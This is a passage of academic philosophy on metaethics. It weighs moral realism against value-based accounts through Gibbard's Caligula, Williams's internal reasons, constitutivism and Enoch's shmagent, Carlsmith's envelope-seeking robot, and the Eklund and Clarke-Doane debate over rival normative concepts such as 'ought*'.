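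Suppose that there are just as many moral standards, and that the visitor's beliefs are true of one and the organiser's of another. Each then knows a moral truth, but they still have to decide whether to hold the games tomorrow. Clarke-Doane infers that practical questions, unlike the question about parallels, call for a single answer, and he thinks this is because they are not questions about facts. Berry, in *Morality and Mathematics Book Review*, doubts the first step. Someone can take a stand on what to do without thinking that her choice specially fits some independent truth, so she need not revive the worry about coincidence. But if Berry is right, that person escapes the worry by giving up the kind of objectivity that the realist wanted to defend.

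### How value-based accounts escape, and at what price

If wrongness is the violation of values people hold, supervenience needs no special explanation. Two arenas alike in every other way are alike in what everyone in them values, so the killing violates those values in both or in neither. If wrongness depends on what people *would* value after reflection, two exactly similar people who reflect in the same way will reach the same values, provided the standard of good reflection is fixed without irreducible moral facts.

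Street's dilemma also disappears on her own view. She holds that selection made us regard broken bones as bad, rather than giving us the ability to notice that they are. They are bad because this attitude survives when we examine it in the light of our other attitudes. Moral beliefs can then match moral truths without luck, because the truths depend on the attitudes that selection produced.

The drawback is that different attitudes would have produced different truths. If we had evolved like lions and reflection had left our values unchanged, there would have been nothing wrong with killing another male's young. Tying the standard to our actual values does not avoid this, since the lion-like people could tie it to theirs. Street does not count the resulting view as realism.

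A more demanding account avoids some of these verdicts but loses part of the advantage. Firth and Railton both rely on an impartial standpoint. If they choose it only because we happen to value impartiality, a lion-like species could choose a different standpoint and be no more mistaken than we are. If they choose it because it is correct whatever anyone values, Street can ask how natural selection would have led us to it.

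## What wrongness demands of someone who does not share the values

A person might know that an act is wrong and still see no reason to avoid it. Philosophers often test this possibility with Allan Gibbard's imaginary version of the Roman emperor Caligula. Gibbard's Caligula wants above all to make other people suffer. He knows all the facts, his values are perfectly coherent, and reflection only confirms them.

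Caligula's victims, unlike the arena captives, reject what he does to them, so most value-based accounts can call the torture wrong. Caligula can agree that he is violating other people's values, since that is part of what he enjoys. Whether he has any reason to stop is a separate question.

### Reasons that start from what a person cares about

Bernard Williams's argument, published in 1979, implies that someone who does not share the values has no reason to act on them. Williams distinguished two ways of understanding the claim that someone has a reason to do something. On the internal interpretation, the claim is true only if the person could become motivated to do it by reasoning soundly from motives he already has. On the external interpretation, it could be true even if no sound reasoning would move him. In a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family want him to join the army because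 the men of the family have always been soldiers, but Owen hates everything about military life. If his family still insist that he has a reason to enlist, they mean an external reason.

For Williams, a person's internal reasons depend on his motives, which include his loyalties, projects and habits of emotional response, and on sound reasoning, which includes imagining vividly what an act would be like. His reasons can therefore differ from what he happens to want. Someone who wants a gin and tonic but mistakes petrol for gin has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it. On this view, many real torturers would have internal reasons to stop, but Caligula would not.

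Williams's argument against external reasons runs roughly as follows:

1. If something is a reason for a person to act, he could act for that reason, and it would then help to explain what he did.
2. Nothing explains an intentional act unless it connects with some motive of the person who acts.
3. An external reason need not connect with any motive he already has. It could explain his act only if he came to believe that he had the reason and the belief gave him a new motive.
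4. For this to count as recognising a reason, he would have to acquire the motive by reasoning correctly, and not through a rousing speech or a blow to the head.
5. But reasoning that produces a new motive has to start from an old one, and none of his leads there.
6. So external reasons could never explain what anyone does, and there are none.

John McDowell rejected step 4 because a person might come to see a reason through something like a conversion, as people sometimes come to appreciate a kind of music that no argument could have made them like. Korsgaard pointed out that step 5 assumes a view about what reasoning can do. If reasoning could lead anyone to care about other people, even Caligula would have an internal reason to stop. Williams's argument therefore does not refute someone who thinks reasoning has this power, though she still has to show that it does.

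Williams thought we could say many things against a man who treats his wife cruelly and does not care, such as that he is ungrateful and brutal, and that things would be better if he were kinder. But if nothing the man cares about supports being kinder, Williams thought it would be false to say that he has a reason to be, and he suspected that people who say so are often bluffing.

Philippa Foot had reached a similar conclusion in 1972 with a different argument. Kant distinguished hypothetical imperatives, which tell someone what to do given what he wants, from categorical ones, which apply whatever he wants. "Take the early train" no longer applies to someone who has decided not to travel, but "Do not torture people" still applies to someone who wants to torture them. Foot noticed that rules of etiquette also apply whatever a person wants. The rule that a guest must answer a formal invitation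 in the third person applies even to a guest who thinks it silly, yet hardly anyone believes that she must therefore have a reason to obey it. So the fact that a moral rule applies to Caligula regardless of his wishes does not show that he has a reason to follow it.

People who think that morality, unlike etiquette, gives reasons even to those who don't care about it have to explain what makes the difference. Foot suspected that they were responding to the strong feeling with which we teach morality. She also denied that someone who rejects morality must be irrational, because she thought irrational people defeat their own purposes. By that standard Caligula is not irrational, since he achieves his.

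Foot did not think this should trouble people who do care. Michael Smith takes his example of the defenders of Leningrad from her paper, where she uses it to support the opposite conclusion. The city's defense depended on their shared love of it, which they might not have had, but this did not dishearten them. Foot thought that people who fight cruelty could likewise see themselves as volunteers. She later gave up this view and argued that a person who is indifferent to such reasons is defective as a human being, much as a wolf that eats with the pack but never hunts with it is defective as a wolf. Caligula might accept that he is defective in this sense and still ask why he should want to be a good example of a human being.

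Street accepts that Caligula has no reason to stop and conclusive reason to go on, because on her Humean constructivism his reasons depend on the values he happens to start with. She makes this easier to accept by asking us to imagine him in detail. Actual cruel people usually want affection or respect, or feel some pity, and those attitudes may give them reasons to stop. Caligula would have none of these attitudes, so he would hardly resemble anyone we have met, and the rest of us would still have every reason to lock him up.

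She treats an example of Parfit's in the same way. Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his pleasures and pains except those that will come on a future Tuesday, and who would therefore choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. Parfit thought this plainly irrational. Suppose the man's preferences change at midnight, so that when Tuesday comes he bitterly regrets the painful operation he has scheduled. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a reply to Street, reports her point that the man's earlier and later selves would then be in conflict. On this description, he seems less like one person making a mistake than like several people with opposed interests. This approach helps less with Caligula, because his victims' pain is just as bad however strange the added details make him.

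### Reasons that apply to Caligula anyway

Realists such as Enoch think that Caligula has a categorical reason to stop. In *The Moral Universe*, Bengson and colleagues add that moral reasons are also "excellent", so they are strong as well as inescapable. They explain both features by the idea that an act can fail to befit the worth of those it affects, as torture does. The reason not to torture a man comes from facts about him, so we should not expect it to vary with Caligula's desires.

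Shafer-Landau had made an argument for categorical reasons before the book, and it starts from blame. Caligula deserves blame for what he did. It would be unfair to blame someone for an act he had no reason to avoid. So Caligula had a reason not to do what he did, even though none of his desires gave him one.

Williams would question whether Caligula deserves blame. In his view, blame works by appealing to a person's wish for the respect of others. If someone has no such wish, we may do better to regard him as hopeless or dangerous, as we would a tiger that eats villagers. This seems too lenient, because Caligula understands what he is doing and a tiger does not. But Gibbard's case also poses a problem for the argument from blame, because no amount of reflection would ever lead this Caligula to see his victims' pain as a reason to stop. Blaming him for ignoring that reason looks a little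 like blaming a colour-blind man for missing a red light. *The Moral Universe* has an appendix on whether an immoralist can gain access to moral reasons. If he can, he probably would not keep his values after every kind of reflection. If he cannot, the realist has to explain why he is still to blame.

### Whether being an agent commits him to morality

Korsgaard offers a way to give Caligula a reason without relying on his desires or on facts independent of all valuing. Her approach is a form of constitutivism, the view that we can derive moral reasons or norms from facts about what it is to be an agent (*Which Moral Requirements Does Constitutivism Support?*, 2016).

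Korsgaard thinks that action, like building a house, has a standard that comes from the activity itself. A person who builds a house has to try to make something that will shelter people. If he does not try, he is doing something else, and if he tries and fails, he has built a bad house. He cannot reject the standard and go on building. For Korsgaard, when a person acts, the whole person must be the author of the movement, not just some impulse inside her. She argues that a person can unify herself in this way only by acting on principles that could be laws for everyone. On this account, a man ruled by one obsession, like Caligula, is barely acting at all.

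Enoch replied in 2006 that even if nobody counts as an agent without a commitment to morality, Caligula can be a "shmagent", who plans and does things much as agents do but lacks that commitment. If someone tells him that shmagents do not really *act*, he can answer that he is content with what they do instead. Enoch thinks the aims built into agency give a person reasons only if she has a reason to be an agent, just as the rules of chess give her reasons only if she has a reason to play chess.

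Defenders of constitutivism, including Luca Ferrero, answer that no one can opt out of agency, because anyone who asks why he should be an agent is already deliberating and so already acting as one. Enoch thinks that being unable to stop being an agent does not give someone a reason to be one. A prisoner whose guards make him play chess every day may have no reason to care whether he wins. Enoch's own case for realism also relies on the fact that we cannot rationally stop deliberating. He can consistently say that this fact entitles us to believe in reasons but does not create them, though this distinction will not reassure someone who doubts that the fact does either.

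The objection would have force even without the word "shmagent". Caligula plans carefully, takes effective means to his ends and resists distractions. If being an agent requires only this, he is already an agent and can keep torturing without failing as one. If it also requires respect for other people, telling him that he falls short only tells him that he fails to meet a moral standard, which he already knew. Some constitutivists try to derive a requirement not to interfere with other people's exercise of their own agency. That would condemn his torture of adults, but it does less to explain why torturing a dog would be wrong.

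### If the moral truth commanded something horrifying

Caligula is an awkward case for people who base reasons on values, but realists face an awkward case too. Suppose you learned that the moral truth, which holds whatever anyone values, requires you to torture children. Would you do it? Eliezer Yudkowsky asked his readers to imagine finding a dreadful command on a stone tablet that records objective morality, and to say what they wished were written on it instead. He suggested that if they wished it recommended kindness, they might simply be kind.

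Most realists would say the moral truth could not have required this, any more than two and two could have made five. But they also think whole societies can be wrong about morality, so they have to allow that someone could wonder whether we are badly wrong too. A person who wonders this has to consider what she would do if she learned the answer.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a robot whose value system assumes that a platinum chest inside Mount Everest holds an envelope containing a ranking of all the worlds the robot could bring about. The robot aims at whichever world it thinks is ranked highest, and treats its own likes and dislikes only as clues to the ranking. If the envelope turned up and the ranking put a world full of torture first, the robot would try to bring about that world without hesitation. If the robot learned that the envelope almost certainly did not exist, it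 would not fall back on its likes and dislikes. It might keep mining the mountain, or act only on the small chance that the envelope existed.

Carlsmith allows that some philosophers may resemble the robot, but doubts that he does. He imagines learning for certain that there are no irreducible moral facts, then finding a deer with its leg caught in barbed wire, frantic with pain. He and a friend would free it. The deer wants to be free, they want that too, and the absence of moral facts does not leave them unsure what to do. He admits that people's reactions to imagined cases are a fallible guide to what their moral judgements assume, but his reaction is fairly good evidence that he cares about the deer.

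Hayward (2019) argues in *Immoral realism* that believing non-naturalism involves a moral fault. Non-naturalists hold that things matter only if there are non-natural facts, and that these facts cause nothing. So on their view, everything a man could observe about his partner, including her pain and their life together, could be exactly as he thinks, and she still might not matter. Hayward compares the non-naturalist to a baseball fan who sincerely believes that nothing matters if the Mets lose tonight. It would be a betrayal to stop caring about a partner because the Mets lost, and Hayward thinks it would be just as much a betrayal to stop because a metaphysical theory turned out to be false.

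A non-naturalist can object that the two cases differ, since the Mets could lose, while moral facts exist necessarily if they exist at all. Hayward replies that we judge people by their attitudes even to impossible situations. Doctor Who could not exist, because he travels in time and changes the past, but someone willing to torture him is still wicked. Realists also sometimes change their minds, as believers in God do, and ought to plan for it. Hayward plans not to sacrifice Isaac at God's command even if he becomes a believer.

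Erdur, in *A Moral Argument Against Moral Realism*, objects to the realist's account of why things are wrong. Someone who said that genocide is wrong because two and two make four would be making a moral mistake, even though two and two necessarily make four, because arithmetic has nothing to do with what is wrong with genocide. Erdur thinks that "because most people disapprove" and "because an independent reality forbids it" are mistakes of the same kind, and that genocide is wrong because of the suffering and loss. In *Both moral realism and relativism are wrong*, she proposes that we give up grand stories about where morality comes from and learn to stand firm in our own convictions.

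Erdur's other objection, in *Moral Realism and the Incompletability of Morality*, is weaker. She imagines that we receive the correct answer to any moral question instantly, as if by telegraph. If a stranger asked someone for money, that person would know what to do without even looking at him. Erdur thinks realists must regard this as moral heaven, and she objects that paying attention to other people is a large part of what morality is for. But a realist can agree that attention matters for its own sake, and the correct answer might include looking at the stranger.

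Bedke puts the complaint as a dilemma. Suppose a perfectly reliable oracle tells non-naturalists that pain lacks the non-natural property they call badness. If they stop minding other people's pain, they are immoral. If they ignore the oracle, they are irrational, because its announcement is excellent evidence about what they say their moral beliefs are about.

### Why suffering matters

Enoch answers Erdur by separating two uses of "because". He and Erdur agree that genocide is wrong because of what its victims suffer. If someone asks why suffering counts against an act at all, Enoch answers that this is a moral fact. The moral fact explains why suffering matters, but it does not replace suffering as the thing we should care about. Similarly, a driver is fined because she parked on the pavement. The law explains why parking there leads to a fine, but it is not another thing she did.

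Chappell makes a related point about motives in *Why Care About Non-Natural Reasons?* A good person cares about the deer, and would be rather chilly if she cared only about the rightness of helping it. Non-naturalists can agree, because they think the non-natural property marks which ordinary features deserve a response. Chappell allows that people sometimes care directly about which features those are. Someone who knows everything about the minds of chickens may still be unsure whether it is wrong to kill happy ones painlessly, and want to know whether their kind of survival is the kind that matters. It doesn't seem perverse of her to want to know this, even if the answer is a non-natural fact.

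This explains why a realist need not be like the robot in ordinary life, but the oracle case still needs an answer. Enoch concedes that he is committed to the claim that if there are no non-natural facts, no act is wrong. He compares it to the claim that if he has no brain, he has no thoughts, which he believes because it follows from a general theory about thinking creatures. If surgeons opened his skull and found it empty, he would give up the theory rather than conclude that he had no thoughts. In the same way, a realist who became convinced that there were no non-natural facts should give up realism and go on believing that torture is wrong.

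This seems a good answer to the charge of immorality, at least for realists who are surer that torture is wrong than they are of any theory about wrongness. It helps Parfit less, because he wrote that nothing would matter if there were no such truths. Hayward had also anticipated that realists might change their theory and keep their morals. He asks why anyone should have believed in non-natural facts if torture could still be wrong without them. Enoch can reply that we often accept the best available explanation of something we would still believe without it. People were right to be sure that the sun was hot before they knew why, and would have stayed sure if their first explanation had failed.

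The stone tablet is a harder case, because imagining it means supposing that the command is true, not merely that the evidence favours it. A realist then has to say that she ought to obey, and that she hopes she would be too horrified to do so. But almost everyone faces some version of this problem. Street's theory would give the same unwelcome answer if her own values, made coherent, turned out to require torture. Hayward suspects that his objection extends to other demanding theories of moral truth. The view that wrongness just is the infliction of needless suffering is the least vulnerable to it. If that view is true, no discovery could separate wrongness from needless suffering, though someone who holds the view could still discover that it is false. Golub (2021), in *Is There a Good Moral Argument Against Moral Realism?*, argues that no version of the moral objection is likely to succeed,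 and that it does not apply to a minimal realism which treats realist claims as part of moral talk.

### What anyone can say to Caligula

If a victim tells Caligula that he has a reason to stop, Street has to say that the victim is mistaken. The victim can truly say that the pain is unbearable and that Caligula is cruel, and the guards may have excellent reasons to overpower him. But on Street's view, a wise friend advising Caligula on how to live would have to tell him to continue, and most people will find that harder to accept than any claim about what exists.

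The realist can say the victim is right, but she then has to accept that a reason can apply to someone it could never motivate, and that Caligula will not discover it however long he reflects. He might also claim a categorical reason of his own to make people suffer. She thinks he is wrong, but every argument she could give him eventually relies on the claim that other people's pain counts, which he denies.

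If a realist cannot persuade Caligula that he has a reason to act otherwise, that does not show that she is mistaken. Evidence is worth trusting even though nobody can argue a man into trusting it if he gives it no weight. Street cannot prove to Caligula that there is no such reason either, since Williams's argument depends on a disputed view of what reasoning can achieve.

Caligula cannot accept the realist's moral fact and remain indifferent to it. Chappell points out that, on the non-naturalist's view, the moral property has no other description under which Caligula could recognise it and then ask whether it counts. To believe that the pain he causes has this property is to believe that the pain is a reason to stop, and someone who believed that and felt no inclination to stop would be failing by his own standards. Gibbard's Caligula never fails by his own standards, so he has to disbelieve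 the realist. They therefore disagree about whether he has a reason to stop, as well as about what they want, and he has no wish to find out which of them is right.

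## Whether a value-independent wrongness settles what to do

Gibbard's Caligula avoids the realist's conclusion only because he doesn't believe it. But a person could believe everything the realist believes and still not know what to do. Suppose a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless a woman beside the track diverts it onto a siding, where it will kill one. Suppose also that realism is true, and that people ought to bring about the fewest deaths, whatever anyone thinks about it. The woman knows this, so she knows that she ought to divert the trolley. She also knows about a rival to "ought", which philosophers write as "ought*". People ought* never to kill, and this too is true whatever anyone thinks about it, so she ought* not to divert the trolley. She could know all this and still not know why she should do what she ought to do rather than what she ought* to do.

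The obvious answer, that she ought to do what she ought to do, is true, but she also ought* to do what she ought* to do. Critics accused reductionists of leaving people to choose between definitions of "wrong". The woman in the trolley case seems to face the same choice between standards, even though nobody there has picked a definition and the facts are as independent of us as any realist could want.

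### Rival normative concepts

*Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts* (Eklund 2026) restates a problem from Eklund's 2017 book, *Choosing Normative Concepts*. The problem depends on normative role, his term for whatever it is about our use of a word like "ought" that makes the word normative. For example, when we conclude that we ought to do something, we usually feel some inclination to do it, and we criticise people who don't. Two concepts are conflicting alternatives if they have the same normative role but refer to different properties. We can imagine a community that grew up with "ought*", a conflicting alternative to "ought", and uses it to deliberate, advise and blame, just as we use "ought". Its members would condemn the woman for diverting the trolley. Their beliefs about what people ought* to do are as accurate as ours about what people ought to do.

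Ought* is a serious rival to our "ought" because the two words share a role. Eklund (2020), in *The Normative Pluriverse*, invents another word, "ought+". You ought+ to do whatever you ought to do, unless it is helping someone cross the street on a Thursday. There are truths about what people ought+ to do, but they don't trouble anyone deciding whether to help a blind man cross on a Thursday. They would be troubling only if a word could, as a matter of its meaning, have the same role as our "ought" and still refer to the property that "ought+" refers to. Normative pluralism, in the form Eklund thinks matters, is the view that words with this role could refer to many different properties.

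In a review of *Choosing Normative Concepts*, McPherson discusses the problem posed by Eklund's character Bad Guy, who does terrible things that fit his own community's concepts perfectly. If you tell Bad Guy that he ought not to have done something, he can correctly reply that he did what he ought* to have done, where "ought*" is his community's counterpart of "ought". He can match every criticism you make of him with one of you, and neither of you need have a false belief. McPherson calls this an "alarming symmetry". Evers and Streumer's anti-moralist was easier to answer, because a non-naturalist could say that no act really is wrong-anti, whereas in Bad Guy's case both properties are real.

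Many realists can accept this. A mere realist, in Eklund's terms, holds only that some basic normative claims are true independently of our minds, so she can accept truths about both ought and ought*. An ardent realist thinks that "reality itself favors certain ways of valuing and acting", as Eklund put it in the book. This is a metaphor, but it expresses something many people want from realism. If ardent realism is true, something must privilege ought over ought*.

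Eklund doubts that anyone can say what this privilege would be. If "privileged" is a normative word, so that the privileged concepts are those we ought to use, then ours are privileged, but Bad Guy's are privileged*, because they are the ones we ought* to use. If it is instead a descriptive word meaning, for example, "simplest", that doesn't address the question of the woman by the track, who was not wondering which concept is simplest. Someone could also always propose a different descriptive feature that favours ought*. The ardent realist might reply that the privilege exists but no one can express it, a response Eklund considers rather desperate. He suspects there may be no further question for the woman to ask once she knows what she ought to do and what she ought* to do.

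### Realism on the cheap

Timothy Williamson defends realism in *Good as Usual* (2025). *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (Clarke-Doane 2026) summarises and criticises the book. Williamson thinks that we often state mind-independent truths when we talk about what is good or right, that we know many of them, and that we can explain this without treating ethics as a special case. On his account there are plenty of properties, and any predicate, such as "wrong", corresponds to one. He calls this "a rather cheap way of establishing realism about value".

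Street imagined two communities whose words for "good" refer to different properties, and argued that no standard independent of everyone's attitudes determines whose sense is better. Williamson questions whether this shows that either community fails to state mind-independent truths. If one language's word for "fish" covers whales and another's doesn't, speakers of both can still state facts about sea creatures. Boyd made much the same point about his own theory in 1988.

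Clarke-Doane agrees with Williamson and thinks that realism is true. But if properties are abundant, then ought*, an alternative to ought, picks out a property just as ought does. Realism then doesn't provide facts that settle what to do, which many realists wanted. In Clarke-Doane's "new open question," which extends Moore's, someone can know that she ought to do an act and still wonder whether to do it.

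He describes killing one to save five in the terms most favourable to the realist. The woman ought to divert the trolley, in whatever sense of "ought" you like. She has most reason to do it, and it would be good and rational. She also ought to be guided by what she ought to do, not by what she ought* to do. But she has most reason* not to divert it, refraining would be good* and rational*, and she ought* to be guided by what she ought* to do. An omniscient expert on language could tell her which property the English word "ought" refers to, but she still wouldn't know whether to pull the lever. If a member of the other community stood next to her, the two could agree on every fact about both properties and still fight over whether to pull the lever.

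In *Objectivity and Evaluation*, Clarke-Doane adds an argument modelled on a law of logic. If a conclusion follows from some premises, it still follows when we add another premise. So if a woman's knowing that she ought to divert the trolley settled whether to do it, the matter should stay settled when she learns that she ought* not to. Clarke-Doane thinks that it doesn't, and infers that knowing she ought to never settled it. A realist has no reason to accept this. The realist can say that facts about ought*, like facts about ought+ on a Thursday, leave the matter settled, and that the woman is confused if they make her hesitate. But the realist then has to explain why ought* is as irrelevant as ought+.

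### Ruling out the rivals

Perhaps no such rival is possible. The rules for using "and" let us infer "P and Q" from P together with Q, and either of them from "P and Q". Arguably only one meaning fits those rules. If the role of "ought" similarly allowed only one reference, Bad Guy's community would refer to the same property as we do, and would have false beliefs about which acts have it. This would also answer the Moral Twin Earth objection.

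Eklund considers this the ardent realist's most promising strategy but doubts that it works. On the best-known theories, the reference of moral words depends on more than their role. Boyd appeals to what regulates their use, for example, and Jackson to widely accepted platitudes. It is also hard to see how a role in guiding action could pick out one property from so many. Even if it could, another community might have normative concepts that are not straightforward counterparts of ours, and we could ask whether to use its concepts or our own. Spiller (2026), in *Understanding the Alternative Normative Concepts*, replies that Eklund relies on an undefended assumption about how normative concepts differ, and that realists who reject it can deny that the supposed alternatives are alternatives.

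But ruling out rival normative concepts would not be enough to show that ours are the right ones. McPherson (2018), in *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity*, imagines a word that obeys the rules for "and" until a certain date and the rules for "or" afterwards. Its rules fix its meaning completely, but nobody thinks that reality favours using it. Lau (2022), in *How to choose normative concepts*, imagines learning that a capricious deity has made it impossible for us to use any normative concepts except our own. The deity's whim would give us no reason to think our concepts were the right ones. These examples seem to show decisively that the lack of an alternative does not make a standard worth following.

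### Whether our concepts fit the world better

A realist might allow that our concepts have rivals but say that ours match real divisions in the world. Philosophers often cite the example of "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to everything else if it is blue. People who sorted things into grue and not grue could say many true things, but this way of sorting seems badly suited to the world.

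Enoch and McPherson (2016), in *What do you mean “This isn’t the question”?*, argue against Scanlon's view that truths about reasons need no support from outside their own domain. They imagine a community of "schmeasoners", who give one another schmeasons in a practice as orderly as our practice of giving reasons but reach very different conclusions. (Similarly, "schmorality" would be a rival to morality.) We want to say that it is bad to respond to schmeasons instead of reasons, but the schmeasoners can say that it is "schbad" to do the reverse. Enoch and McPherson think that only a realist who treats normative facts as a substantial part of the world can say that we are tracking "the normative structure of reality" and the schmeasoners are not. Scanlon had answered that conclusions about such counter-reasons conflict with ours only if they are really about reasons. They reply that their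 question was whether the schmeasoners are missing something, not whether the two communities disagree.

It is unclear whether structure of this kind would help the woman by the track. Eklund imagines two communities with different words for "tasty". One community's word happens to refer to a more fundamental property because its speakers like food that contains a particular chemical element. Nobody would conclude that they have better taste. Similarly, if minimising deaths were closer to basic physics than refraining from killing, the woman would learn nothing about whether to pull the lever. Enoch and McPherson mean *normative* structure, which is more relevant, but then Bad Guy can say that his concepts match the world's normative* structure.

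McPherson's answer is that some normative properties have real authority and others do not. Chess variants with different rules don't trouble us, because those rules are not supposed to have authority over everything we do. An authoritative property is by definition objectively set apart from its rivals, so two authoritative properties cannot require opposite acts. If ought has this authority, ought* lacks it, and calling ought* "authoritative*" does not give it authority. Anyone who insists that the two are still on a par must be denying that any property has authority. McPherson points out that this is nihilism about authority, which realists already knew they had to answer. If someone asks why authority matters, a realist who thinks authority has no further explanation can say that to matter is to have authority.

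McPherson is right that the symmetry between the two communities does not show that there is no authority. To reach that conclusion, the argument must also assume that nothing sets one property apart, which the ardent realist denies. But McPherson's reply does not give the woman a way to find out which property has authority. She would naturally assume that ought does, just as a member of the other community would assume that ought* does.

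Lau distinguishes the theoretical question of which concepts are privileged from the practical question of which to use. He suggests that a realist could define privilege by saying what it consists in, as chemists did when they identified water with H2O. But chemists had samples of water and an agreed way to test the definition, whereas we can understand privilege only through the normative concepts whose privilege is in doubt. He concludes that no single argument refutes ardent realism, but that it may "die a death by a thousand cuts".

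He also describes a "satisfied" ardent realist, who still believes that our concepts are privileged but gives up trying to prove it from neutral ground. Lau finds this reasonable, since every argument has to start somewhere, and compares it to believing in the external world without having refuted the sceptic. But the position is harder to accept because satisfied realists in the other community can defend their own concepts in exactly the same way.

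### Whether there is a question left to ask

Realists can also say that once the woman knows she ought to pull the lever, that knowledge settles whether to pull it, so she has no further question. Clarke-Doane asks what "settles" means. If it describes a factual relation between her knowledge and her decision, then there is a rival relation, settling*, and knowing that she ought* to refrain settles* the matter the other way. If calling the matter settled expresses a commitment to pulling the lever, then the commitment, rather than any fact, has closed the question.

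In a symposium published in 2025 on Clarke-Doane's work, Sarah McGrath argues that some facts plainly do settle questions that are not about facts. For example, facts about what will happen settle what to expect. Clarke-Doane (2024), in *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath*, answers that what will happen does not imply what we *ought* to expect, and that someone with doubts about logic can question even the simplest inference. This is not convincing, because anyone who knows that it will rain already expects rain and has nothing left to settle. But the same explanation limits McGrath's example, since believing that it will rain is the same as expecting it. Her comparison helps the realist only if believing that one ought to pull the lever is the same as intending to pull it, and most realists deny this.

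McGrath also suggests that normative notions may have no starred rivals. Some philosophers think this about consciousness, since they find it impossible that a creature could lack consciousness but have another property that is almost the same. Clarke-Doane replies that even if ought were the only property of its kind, the woman could still wonder whether to consult it at all, instead of going by the ordinary facts. To decide whether to help a drowning child, you need to know that the child is drowning and that you can help, but you don't also need to know that helping would be good.

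McGrath is willing to accept this picture of deliberation, and proposes that moral theories explain why the things to do are the things to do. Clarke-Doane objects that moral theory would then be no more practical than psychology. But not every decision is like the one about the drowning child. The person in Chappell's example who is unsure about killing happy chickens has no more ordinary facts to learn. If she could learn from moral theory which of those facts count, the theory would be practical enough.

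### Whether only a decision can settle it

Clarke-Doane concludes that the woman's remaining question is about what to do, and that she can answer it only by deciding. He thinks only non-cognitivists such as Gibbard avoid the new open question. They identify the question of what we ought to do with the question of what to do, and treat the latter as more basic. In *Realism, Objectivity and Evaluation*, he argues that there can be any number of properties like ought, but that decisions have no such rivals because the woman cannot both pull the lever and leave it alone.

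Eklund denies that expressivism helps the ardent realist. Blackburn can say that cruelty would be wrong whatever anyone thought of it, but a mere realist can say that too. Gibbard identifies an "ought" that comes last before action, and perhaps everyone who deliberates must have a concept with that role, but it does not follow that everyone's concept refers to the same property. Expressivists who think that calling a claim true adds nothing to making it can offer a quicker argument. If "I ought to pull the lever" and "I ought* to pull the lever" both voice approval of pulling it, anyone who accepts one as true will accept the other, so the two can never differ in truth. Eklund replies that this shows how one speaker voices her approval but leaves open whether anything backs it.

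Camil Golub, an expressivist, argues that if two communities' concepts really compete, the question of which is right is an ordinary normative one. On his view, we can therefore argue that our claims are true and the other community's are false. Eklund asks what would make this the case. If the answer is something about the world, realists can give it too. If it is the role of "ought", expressivists face the same difficulties as realists who appeal to that role. Eklund therefore finds no solution available only to expressivists.

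Clarke-Doane could accept all of this, because he does not offer expressivism to show that reality favours ought. Eklund allows that the question of what to do might call for a decision and not a belief, which would explain why something still seems unsettled once all the facts are known. But he warns that "what to do" may just mean "what I ought to do", in which case it has a rival as well. On Clarke-Doane's proposal, the woman is neither ignorant of anything nor confused. But the proposal replaces the ardent realist's question with one that no fact could answer, so it is a reason to give up ardent realism.

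Lau thinks facts often settle what to do. When someone craving ice cream learns there is some in her freezer, she goes and gets it. Learning that an act is right similarly settles the matter for a virtuous person. But on the view of practical reasoning that best explains these cases, the facts settle the matter because of ends the person already has. If the woman by the track pulls the lever because she cares about doing what she ought to do, one of her values has settled it. A realist could look instead for an aim built into action itself, as Korsgaard does, but philosophers disagree about whether that aim is to make oneself a unified agent, to understand what one is doing, or to meet challenges. Lau doubts that using the privileged concepts would serve any of these aims. The realist would also have to answer Enoch's objection about shmagents.

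### Which side the problem hurts more

Clarke-Doane's argument applies to anyone who thinks that judgements about what we ought to do state facts, which includes most people who base wrongness on values. If an act is wrong when it violates the values the woman would hold after full and coherent reflection, we can also ask whether it violates the values she would hold after a slightly different process. Likewise, we can imagine contractors unlike Milo's who would choose a different social order, and an observer whose temperament differs from that of Firth's. The woman can know what all of them would condemn and still wonder whose judgement to follow.

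This question is less pressing for a value-based account that stays close to the woman's present values. Street's constructivism derives her reasons from what she already cares about, and caring about something means being disposed to act on it. This explains why she does not usually feel the need to choose between her own values and a stranger's. It does not show that her values are better, and Street never claimed that it did. The further an account moves from her present values, towards an impartial observer or an ideal contract, the more its verdicts resemble facts she could know and ignore.

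Some realists also lose little. Williamson can still say there are mind-independent truths about value. A philosopher who identifies wrongness with inflicting needless suffering can admit that rival properties exist and say she cares about suffering. Railton already accepts that a rational person may have no reason to be just.

The problem is worst for realists who want normative facts for their role in deciding how to act. Enoch holds that deliberation commits us to irreducible normative truths, and that these truths are for deciding what to do. If the woman can know all of them and still have to decide, it is much less obvious that they are indispensable to her. He can reply, as McPherson does, that one set of truths has real authority, and Eklund's and Clarke-Doane's arguments don't prove him wrong. But an arena organiser could then ask why he should be guided by that authority and not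 by authority*. If Enoch answers that "authoritative" just means "should guide him", he is relying on the meaning of a word, as the austere metaethicist did when the woman in the crowd asked which standard she should use.
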